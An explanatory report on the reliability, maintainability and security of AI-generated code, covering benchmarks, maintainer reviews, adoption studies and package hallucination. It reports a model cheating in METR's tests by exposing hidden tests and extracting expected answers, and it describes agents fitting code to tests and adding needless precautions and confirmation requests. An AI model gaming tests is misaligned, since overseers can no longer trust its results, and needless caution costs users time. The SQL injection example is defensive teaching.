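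The same multiple of human time can also be a bigger step for a model at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks of between about two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Once a model can do the shortest of these, it can soon do the longest, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase, so it is risky to read it as showing steady growth in ability, particularly in its earlier years.

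A newer problem is that models cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. SWE-bench also relies on hidden tests, so scores of this kind now depend partly on how carefully someone has checked the runs.

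A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that a developer wants to hand over. METR (2026) doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If faults in the tasks kept every model's success rate at 98%, the calculated 99% horizon would be zero for all of them. There is therefore little direct evidence about how long a task can be before an agent stops being nearly always right.

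### What these tests cover and leave out

HumanEval covers short functions, SWE-bench covers bug repairs and small additions in existing projects, and METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Together they cover much of the coding phase: finding the place to change, writing the code, running it and correcting it.

Almost all of these tasks have a clear goal and can be checked automatically. METR describes its own tasks as "much 'cleaner' than real economically valuable labor". It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged the whole result rather than just whether it passed the tests. An agent can pass every test with a change that the project's maintainers would reject.

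The human times have a similar limitation. The people METR pays come to each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. A developer who has maintained the same code for years might need much less time. That developer also knows things that no issue mentions, such as why the reminders go out on the due date. METR's tasks also leave out working with other people, which most human projects that last for months depend on.

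Models have probably improved most on the kind of work that benchmarks measure, because unit tests also supply the reward in much of their training. METR's November update supports this. It included a few tasks that depend on judgement, and in one, models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models are improving on such tasks too, though. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

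Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, and these are far lower than METR's. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to compare horizons at 80% reliability. Faisal puts these horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam's estimates of METR horizons for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

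A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't directly measure how well METR's results apply to ordinary software work. Naam had no METR measurements for these models and estimated them from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability. The internal tasks also come from AI research, where a request may be vague or even impossible to fulfil. A bug that turns an invoice page red a day early is much better defined, and the code around it usually has tests.

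In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Much of Epoch's work is research and writing, so the result is weaker evidence of whether the same models could fix a bug in Epoch's code.

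## What is wrong with generated code that passes its tests?

A unit test checks code only on the inputs that the test's author thought of. Code that passes may still give wrong results on other inputs, and even correct code may be hard for the next developer to understand or change. People write code with the same problems, so an error rate for generated code is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison, and some of the best-known rates lack one.

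### How thin tests hide errors

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how many errors the tests in HumanEval missed. They counted an average of 9.6 tests per problem and raised this to 764 with a program called EvalPlus. For each problem, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and asked it for about 30 difficult inputs. EvalPlus then produced up to a thousand more by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It ran the reference solution and the generated code on each input and compared their outputs, so nobody had to work out the expected results.

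One HumanEval problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's function sorted the shared elements but then removed the repeats by turning the list into a Python set, which does not keep its elements in order. Small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in order, so the function passed the original tests. When both lists are 6, 8, 1, it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

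GPT-4 by then solved 88.4% of the problems under the original tests, but 76.2% under the larger set. About 20 of the 145 functions that passed the original tests were therefore wrong. ChatGPT fell from 73.2% to 63.4%, and two openly available models that had scored no better than ChatGPT now scored higher. The choice of tests mattered more than the number. Liu and colleagues picked out the most useful tests, about 16 per problem, and these caught nearly as many errors as all 764.

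People wrote the reference solutions, and 18 of the 164 (11%) had defects: ten had faulty logic, five missed an unusual input and three were too slow. One of them rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date. Among the GPT-4 functions that had passed the original tests, 14% had defects. The comparison is rough, and nobody designed it as a fair test, but it suggests that short functions written by people also fail fairly often under thorough testing.

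### What project maintainers reject

The tests in SWE-bench come from real projects, but they cover only part of what a reviewer looks for. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-generated changes, written for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main analysis covered those that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change and gave a reason if they would not. They did not know which changes came from AI, although they may have guessed in some cases.

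The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. Reviewers have different standards, and a project's standards can change over time. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Across the three projects, the gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Using the maintainers' judgments instead of the tests also greatly shortened the time horizons that METR calculated from these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 minutes.

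The maintainers chose between three main reasons for rejection:

- The change did not solve the reported problem, or it contained a bug.
- The change broke other code.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that many rejections were for basic functional errors, not only poor style. The problems also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes had functional faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

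The comparison with the 68% for human changes favors people, because human developers had usually revised their changes after comments from reviewers, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. However, the maintainers were lenient in one respect, because they ignored missing tests. The newest model in the review dates from September 2025, so the models of late 2026 may well do better.

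OpenAI points out that some of SWE-bench's tests are also too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. This seems to have had little effect on the review. The maintainers looked at some failed changes for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that bad code passes these tests much more often than good code fails them.

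### Six kinds of fault

The team with the red invoices could run into any of the following faults, and its tests might catch none of them.

An agent can misread the requirement. Suppose it is asked to show overdue invoices in red, but takes "overdue" to mean "unpaid" and writes `colour = "red" if not invoice.paid else "black"`. A test with an unpaid invoice due last month and a paid one will pass, but an unpaid invoice that is not due until next month will also turn red. If the agent also writes the test, the test may contain the same misunderstanding. In the maintainers' review, this would count as a failure to solve the reported problem.

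A missed edge case is an unusual input that the code does not handle. To show how late a customer usually pays, an agent might write `average = sum(days_late) / len(days_late)`. This works for customers who have paid late at least once, but if a customer has always paid on time, the list is empty and the program crashes when it tries to divide by zero. The extra inputs in EvalPlus exposed errors of this kind, but its figures date from 2023 and do not separate these errors from other faults in logic.

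A model may also call a function that does not exist, such as `invoice.days_overdue()` in a project that never defines it. Python normally reports the problem only when it reaches that line, so code can pass its tests with such a call in a part they never run, such as the steps that follow a failed payment. An agent that runs its own code is more likely to catch the error than a single-pass model such as Codex (2021). Invented package names also create a security risk.

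Duplicated code often works at first. An agent that overlooks the existing `is_overdue` might write `def is_late(invoice): return invoice.due_date <= today()` for another page. If a developer later corrects `<=` to `<` in `is_overdue`, invoices due today will still appear as late on the other page.

The evidence on duplication is weaker than this example might suggest. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. The share of duplicated lines rose by about 7% relative to the comparison projects, a difference that could be due to chance. SonarQube, which the study used to measure duplication, usually counts a passage as duplicated only if it repeats at least ten statements or 100 tokens, so it would miss a short copy like `is_late`.

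Needless defensive code guards against something that cannot happen. Suppose the database refuses to store an invoice without a due date. An agent might still write:

```python
try:
    due = invoice.due_date
except Exception:
    due = None
```

These lines make the function longer and can hide a fault. If someone later renames `due_date`, the program will continue without a date instead of reporting an error, and overdue invoices may stop turning red.

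*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take needless precautions. It used 200 tasks built from 50 open-source projects, each in two versions that differed in a single fact, such as whether two processes could write to the same file at once. In one version, that fact made a certain precaution unnecessary. Eight models attempted the tasks in Claude Code or the Codex agent, for a total of 9,600 runs.

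When the precaution was unnecessary, the agents took it anyway in 24% of runs on average, ranging from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. Without the reassuring fact, the average was 48%, so the agents responded to the evidence, but not reliably. More capable models were not clearly better at this. Of the runs with a needless precaution, 92.7% still passed the tests.

These rates cover more than defensive code, because Luo and colleagues also counted needless backups, repeated test runs and requests to confirm a decision that the user had already made. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke such behaviour, so the rates do not measure how common it is in everyday work. The study also has no human rate for comparison, because its 20 developers judged the agents' work instead of doing the tasks. All the runs they judged had completed the task, but the developers would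 have accepted the result unchanged in 38% of cases with a needless precaution, compared with 78% of cases without one.

Finally, an agent can fit its code to the tests instead of the task. If the only test uses an invoice due on 1 March 2026, the line `return invoice.due_date == date(2026, 3, 1)` passes but is useless for nearly every other invoice. Few cases are this obvious. An agent might handle the tested inputs separately from the rest, or extract the expected answers from the test files, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Hidden tests with different inputs catch the crude versions if the agent cannot find those tests.

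### Which agent changes get merged, and which need repair?

Reviewers reject many faulty changes before they reach the main code. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected 9,428 pull requests by agents in 489 popular Python projects, up to 20 November 2025. The projects merged 77% of them, but the share differed greatly between tools:

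| Agent | Merged | Rejected | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (agent) | 5,451 | 606 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 166 | 53 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 874 | 385 | 69% |
| Cursor | 291 | 250 | 54% |
| Devin | 512 | 843 | 38% |

Codex (agent) accounts for almost two thirds of the pull requests, and the projects merged only 55% of the rest. The table is not a ranking of code quality, partly because the data leave out some failed attempts. GitHub's agent saves its work to a draft pull request, so researchers can count its failures, but a bad change that a developer discards before opening a pull request never appears. Developers may also give different tools different kinds of work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that narrow, clearly defined tasks generally had higher merge rates than tasks that required a broad understanding of the project.

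Researchers compared how often 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and the same number by people introduced bugs. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce a bug as the human ones, or less likely, and most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. The comparison covered only changes that had passed review.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, reached a less favourable result by following individual lines of code. They studied 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026, using the marks that agents leave in commits to separate agent-written lines from human ones. For each line, they recorded whether a later commit changed or deleted it. They also classified the purpose of that commit, because a bug fix, unlike a new feature, counts against the original line.

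Overall, later commits changed or removed agent-written lines at about the same rate as human-written ones. The estimated rate was 11% higher for agents, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 15% lower to 45% higher. But bug fixes changed a larger share of the agent-written lines within 180 days, 4.0% compared with 2.7% of the human-written ones. After adjusting for differences between projects and file types, Xia and Miller estimated that the rate of bug fixes was about 50% higher for agent-written lines.

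A bug fix can also change lines that were not at fault, and people may give agents more bug-prone tasks. The human group probably includes some undetected AI-assisted code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. The confidence interval for the difference in bug fixes extends down to 6%, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. One compared pull requests in Python projects up to November 2025, and the other tracked lines in a different group of projects for another six months. A pull request that introduces one bug counts once in the first study, but in the second, the same bug could count as one changed line or a hundred, depending on the repair. The evidence so far suggests at most a modest extra repair burden after merging.

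People did slightly more than half of the bug fixes on agent-written lines, and agents did the rest. In projects where agents had written a larger share of the code, a larger share of people's commits in the following month were also repairs. Review seems to matter too, since for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review, later changes to agent-written code rose by about 6% relative to human code. However, the project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined explained, in total, only about 6% of the variation between projects. They also found more security weaknesses in the agents' code.

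### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

Tracking lines shows what happened to particular pieces of code, but not whether the project as a whole became harder to maintain. Comparing a project before and after adoption would not show this either, because most active projects grow and become more complicated with or without AI. He and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period.

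Suppose a project has 1,000 code warnings before it adopts Cursor and 1,500 some months later. A similar project without Cursor goes from 1,000 to 1,200 over the same months. The estimated effect of Cursor is:

(1,500 − 1,000) − (1,200 − 1,000) = 300 extra warnings

Without Cursor, the first project would presumably have reached 1,200 warnings too, so it has 25% more than expected. Subtracting the change in the other project removes whatever affected both, such as a quiet holiday season or general growth in open-source activity.

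He et al. applied this idea to 806 GitHub projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated adoption by the first commit that contained a Cursor settings file. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had the same main programming language and similar activity and growth over the previous months. They fitted a statistical model to the months without Cursor to estimate each project's usual level and the changes that all projects shared, then used it to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor. The estimated effect is the average gap between the actual and predicted values.

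The method depends on the assumption that adopters and comparison projects would have developed in parallel without Cursor. Nobody can observe this directly, so the researchers could only check whether the two groups had developed in parallel before adoption, and they had. But if a team adopted Cursor just as it started a large rewrite, the estimated effect of Cursor would include some of the effects of the rewrite.

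After adoption, SonarQube reported 30% more warnings than predicted, and its complexity score for the code was 42% higher than predicted. The warnings point to possible bugs, security problems and code that is hard to maintain, though some are false alarms. The complexity score is meant to reflect how hard the code is to understand, and rises with features such as nested conditions. Both increases lasted, whereas the rise in the amount of code written faded after two months.

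Much of the increase came from the amount of code, since more code usually means more warnings, whoever writes it. In a further analysis that accounted more closely for each project's growth, adopting Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects. The 9% is better evidence than the 42% that the code itself was more complicated, because the 42% partly reflects the larger amount of code.

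Developers in both groups may have used Copilot or ChatGPT, so the comparison is not between AI and no AI. A settings file shows that someone set up Cursor, but not how much the team used it. The increases in warnings and complexity were larger in projects where the people who edited the settings file also made at least 80% of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused the increases.

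*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used the same method to study autonomous agents, which most of the projects in the study adopted between May and July 2025. In 401 projects with no visible earlier use of an AI code editor, warnings rose by 18% and complexity by 35%. In 117 projects that had already used one, complexity rose by 43%. Warnings rose about as much as in the first group, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Duplication changed little in either group.

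These results are less reliable than those for Cursor. Two months before an agent's first pull request, complexity was already higher than predicted in the projects that had been using an AI editor. The agent cannot have caused that increase, so these projects probably already differed from their comparison group. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The AI editor may have added some of the complexity.

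### Can other developers still change the code?

A complexity score measures maintainability only indirectly. A more direct test is to give the code to a developer who did not write it and see how long a change takes. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. This produced 39 solutions written with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. If AI had made the code harder to understand, the developers who received solutions written with AI should have needed more time.

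The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI, 21% less than the 173 minutes for code written without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. The quality of the finished code did not differ significantly either.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 participants in the second phase for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They had 75, which gave them a chance of about 57%. Nearly half of all participants did not finish in one sitting, so many of the completion times are their own estimates. Although the code was randomly assigned to participants in the second phase, the developers who wrote it in the first phase had largely chosen for themselves whether to use AI. The result makes a very large loss of maintainability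 unlikely in this setting, but a moderate loss or gain would also fit the data.

The trial and the Cursor study also measured quality differently. The Cursor study used a project's total complexity, which rises when a tool produces more code. The trial averaged its score across files, so the score can stay high however much code there is. One trial participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large ready-made library, and got the second-highest quality score of the first phase. Each file may have been easy enough to read, but the next developer had far more to look through.

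Participants in the trial produced their solutions between October 2024 and January 2025. They mostly used Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The application was small, and each solution had gone through only one round of AI-assisted work. A project in which agents add code every day for a year could be much harder to change, especially if nobody on the team has read most of the code.

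## Is generated code less secure than code people write?

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit, for example to read other people's data or take over a server. Studies that compare programmers with and without an AI assistant disagree about whether the assistant makes vulnerabilities more common. There is stronger evidence that coding agents often leave vulnerabilities in their code when nobody mentions security. In a benchmark from October 2026, most of the leading agents produced working code for about 90% of the tasks, but none produced code that was both working and secure for much more than 25%.

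### Why insecure code passes its tests

Suppose the invoice website gets a search box where customers can look up one of their invoices by its number. The program sends the database a query in SQL, the language that most databases use. Both of these versions work:

```python
# Insecure
query = f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer_id = {customer_id} AND number = '{number}'"
db.execute(query)

# Safe
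query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer_id = ? AND number = ?"
db.execute(query, (customer_id, number))
```

The insecure version pastes whatever the customer types into the command. If someone types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a number, the command ends with `number = '' OR '1'='1'`. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the page shows every customer's invoices. This attack is called SQL injection. The safe version sends the typed text separately from the command, so the database only compares it with the invoice numbers and finds no match.

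A unit test that searches for invoice 1047 passes with both the safe and the unsafe version. Only a test with hostile input would fail on only the unsafe one, and a developer who thinks of that test probably already knows the safe version. Reinforcement learning with ordinary unit tests has the same problem, because both versions get the same reward.

Public code contains many examples of both safe and unsafe code, and a model learns the common patterns whether or not they are safe. It also learns outdated practices. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of MD5, a method that programmers once widely used to protect stored passwords. Researchers have since broken it, but it remains in many public projects, so models still learn to suggest it.

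A completion tool can also spread a project's existing weaknesses, because the surrounding code affects what it suggests. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave Copilot the same database task with small variations. In the original version, 6 of its 25 suggestions allowed SQL injection. None of 18 suggestions did when the file already contained another query written safely, but 17 of 18 did when that other query was insecure.

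### How often Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable

The database task was one part of the study by Pearce and colleagues, the first large test of Copilot's security. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, most of them based on a public list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, and asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to complete each one. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Copilot's top suggestion was vulnerable for 24 of the 54 unfinished programs in the main group. The rate depended on the weakness. For example, 60% of the programs that opened files let a user reach files outside the permitted folder, while 19% of those that displayed a user's text on a web page let an attacker insert code into the page.

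The main objection is that Pearce and colleagues designed each scenario so that a simple, working answer could contain the weakness, so the 40% is not the share of all Copilot code that was vulnerable. Another study cited by Sandoval and colleagues found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of Copilot's output on HumanEval's ordinary functions. Pearce and colleagues also did not check whether the programs worked, and nobody gave the same scenarios to human programmers.

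Asare and Nagappan (2022) compared Copilot with human developers in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* They collected vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects and had Copilot complete the code from the point where each developer had introduced the vulnerability. Copilot repeated the vulnerability about 33% of the time and wrote the developers' later fix about 25% of the time. They concluded that Copilot was not as bad as people. However, the comparison favours Copilot because it includes only cases where the developers had failed. The remaining 42% or so of the suggestions matched neither version, so some of them may have contained other faults.

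### What happens when people use an assistant

Developers can reject or repair a bad suggestion, so the security of an assistant's output does not settle how secure the finished code will be. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, tested this with 47 participants, 85% of them students. Chance assigned 33 to work with an assistant based on Codex (2021) and 14 to work without one. Both groups could search the web. The shares of secure answers were:

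| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

On every task, participants with the assistant were on average more confident that their answers were secure. Those who trusted it most tended to do worse. On the folder task, assistant users who gave insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who gave secure answers. Most of the secure answers differed considerably from anything the assistant had produced.

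The study's weak point is its small size. When Perry and colleagues combined all the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the difference in security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). One of the best-known results is also uncertain. The paper's text says that 36% of the assistant group wrote database code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others (one person out of 14). But the paper's breakdown of the answers puts the second figure at 21% (three people), in which case the difference could easily be due to chance.

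*Lost at C* reports a more reassuring result from a randomized trial. Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, with or without suggestions from a Codex model. The students with suggestions produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. In their code, 63% of the bugs were in parts they had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. Many of the 105 students who signed up dropped out, but the result fits the C task in the other study, which also showed no large difference. An assistant may do more harm when the security risk comes from choosing a library or building a database query than when it comes from handling memory in C.

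A later study suggests that professionals also write insecure code without AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 developers complete two Java tasks, one with Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with permission. Copilot helped many more people get the Gmail task working, but nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot. For example, nobody checked that the server they connected to in the encryption task had the right name. Participants knew that the researchers would assess security, yet only two deliberately raised it with Copilot.

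None of these experiments tested agents that write most of the code. Xia and Miller found more security weaknesses in agents' code, but not in a controlled comparison.

### Packages that do not exist

Models can also create a risk by inventing package names. Developers install most packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model predicts a likely name, which may not be a real one. Some packages also have two names. For instance, Python developers install an image library as `Pillow` but refer to it in their code as `PIL`. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, suggests that several models may learn the same mistake from tutorials that confuse such names.

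Installing a package whose name the model invented usually fails. However, anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can query a model many times, collect the names it invents and upload malicious code under one of them. When the model later suggests that name, a developer who trusts the suggestion installs the attacker's code. Checking that the package exists no longer helps, because the attacker has created it. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), the attack was named slopsquatting in April 2025.

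Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The models generated 205,474 different nonexistent package names.

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was now about as reliable as the commercial ones. The best result was no better than GPT-4 Turbo's in 2024. All five models invented 104 names in common, so a malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

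Attackers do not seem to have exploited invented package names much so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names. At least one of those packages contained malware, while others may have been harmless or even protective. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that looking up real packages before generating code cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models. Some of those models were very small, which helps explain the high starting rate. Churilov's models did not look anything up, so an agent that searches the registry may invent fewer packages.

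### How secure is the code of current agents?

The benchmarks in earlier sections reward working code, whether or not it is secure. Newer ones also run tests that attack the finished program. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built theirs from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. They removed the code that had contained each vulnerability and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. Each vulnerability yielded three tasks, ranging from filling in functions to rebuilding a large part of the project, for a total of 450.

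The descriptions never mention security. This imitates vibe coding, which *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines as describing the software in ordinary language and checking the result by running it instead of reading the code. The agents did not see the tests and had no internet access.

Claude Fable 5 did best, writing code that both worked and was secure for 25.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 24.7%, and the other four models scored between 16.4% and 22.0%. Five of the six produced working code for roughly 90% of the tasks, so most of their working solutions were vulnerable. The newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were not among the six.

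One task required an agent to rebuild a feature that imports uploaded files. The model Kimi-K3 wrote 207 lines and 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a bug triggered by damaged archives. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the files with a method that lets their contents create objects inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same method and passed.

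The agents did best on memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, with 34% of attempts both working and secure. The figure was below 1% when the danger was revealing information to the wrong person. Wu and colleagues explain that a careful programmer checks the length of a list without being asked, but requests often omit the rules about who may see what. Both versions of the invoice query include `customer_id`, which restricts the search to the customer's own invoices. If a developer just asks for a search by invoice number, an agent might leave that condition out. Any customer could then open a stranger's invoice by typing its number, even if the program passed that number to the database safely.

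These low scores are better evidence that agents can overlook serious vulnerabilities in realistic projects than of how often they do so in everyday work. As in the 2021 Copilot study, the researchers chose tasks that invite vulnerabilities. They also favoured large projects and long repairs, so the three-quarters failure rate does not apply to all agent-written code. No human programmers attempted the tasks for comparison. Agents score much higher elsewhere. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced working and secure code in 86.7% of attempts at 48 other tasks, without any security instruction.

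### Does it help to ask for secure code?

The simplest remedy, adding a security instruction to the request, did not work with the original Copilot, whose model had not been trained to follow instructions. When Pearce and colleagues added "in a secure manner" to a comment in their database task, the number of vulnerable suggestions rose from 6 to 10 out of 25.

Current models respond better, though not always. Wu and colleagues repeated their benchmark with four of the models and added one sentence asking for secure code. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* tested a similar instruction, and *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested a list of explicit security requirements on BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications. The shares of attempts that were both working and secure were:

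| Test | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Wu and colleagues: GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Wu and colleagues: Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| Wu and colleagues: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| 48 other tasks: Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| BaxBench: explicit requirements | 61% | 64% |

Adding one sentence takes almost no effort, so the gains for the first three models make it worth doing. But more than half of their attempts still failed, and the sentence hardly helped with the agents' worst weakness, revealing information to the wrong person.

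An instruction can also make a program safer but less likely to work. On BaxBench, the share of working solutions that withstood every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But the test had only 28 solutions of each kind and, judging from the figures, the number that worked fell from 26 to 21. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also wrote more secure programs but fewer working ones.

### Scanners and second opinions

Many teams use a static analyser, a scanner that searches code for dangerous patterns without running it. Pearce and colleagues used GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, to detect SQL injection, but they had to judge 14 of their 54 main scenarios by hand, including all those about missing login checks, exposed personal data and poorly protected passwords. These overlap with the weaknesses that agents most often leave in, because scanners, like agents, lack information about who is supposed to see an invoice, for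 example. Mousavi and colleagues tried a scanner built to find misused security functions, but it missed the relevant faults in their encrypted-connection task, and they found no scanner for the Gmail task. None of these studies measured how much safer an agent's code becomes when the agent receives a scanner's warnings.

A model can also review finished code. Mousavi and colleagues went back to 38 of their participants' conversations with Copilot and asked it to improve the code based on security best practices. It fixed 13 of 14 cases where the code allowed outdated encryption, but only 42% of the missing server-name checks. In the Gmail task, it failed to mention three of the missing protections. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* reports better results for a system that has the model evaluate its own code. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, the system produced working,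 secure code in 93.3% of attempts, compared with 87.9% for Claude Code with a security instruction.

A second model might find flaws that the first one missed. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models produced a secure solution for 44% of the tasks, while the best single model did so for 25.1%. They suggest using a second model as a reviewer, but they did not test this. A team would reach 44% only if it had all six solutions and always recognised a secure one. A model may also be better or worse at finding faults in finished code than at writing secure code.

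Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used download tool curl, has seen AI both hinder and help security work. Michels and colleagues report that he closed the project's reward programme for security reports after a flood of worthless AI-generated ones. But he also says that skilled people using AI have found deep vulnerabilities that no earlier tool had detected.

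## Which parts of coding get faster, and what takes up the saved time?

Even a very good coding tool saves little time for a developer who spends most of the week on other things. In June and July 2024, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025, *Time Warp*) asked 6,000 randomly selected Microsoft developers in India and the United States how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over their last five working days. The 484 who completed the survey spent about 11% of their time coding new features, 12% on communication and meetings, 9% on debugging, 6% on designing systems and 5% on reviewing code. They wanted to spend about 20% on coding.

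The coding phase takes up more than 11% of the week, because it also includes debugging and writing tests, which the survey listed separately. The figures come from a single company during a push to improve security, and only 8% of the invited developers responded. Smaller or broader surveys give higher shares. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers estimated that they spent 29% of a normal week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests, a total of 53%. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a JetBrains survey that put the share above 60%, counting debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

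These differences greatly affect the possible savings. If a tool halves the time spent writing new features, a developer who spends the Microsoft average on that work would save about two hours in a 40-hour week. If it halves the whole coding phase, a developer who spends 53% of the week on that phase would save more than ten hours.

### Which tasks take less time

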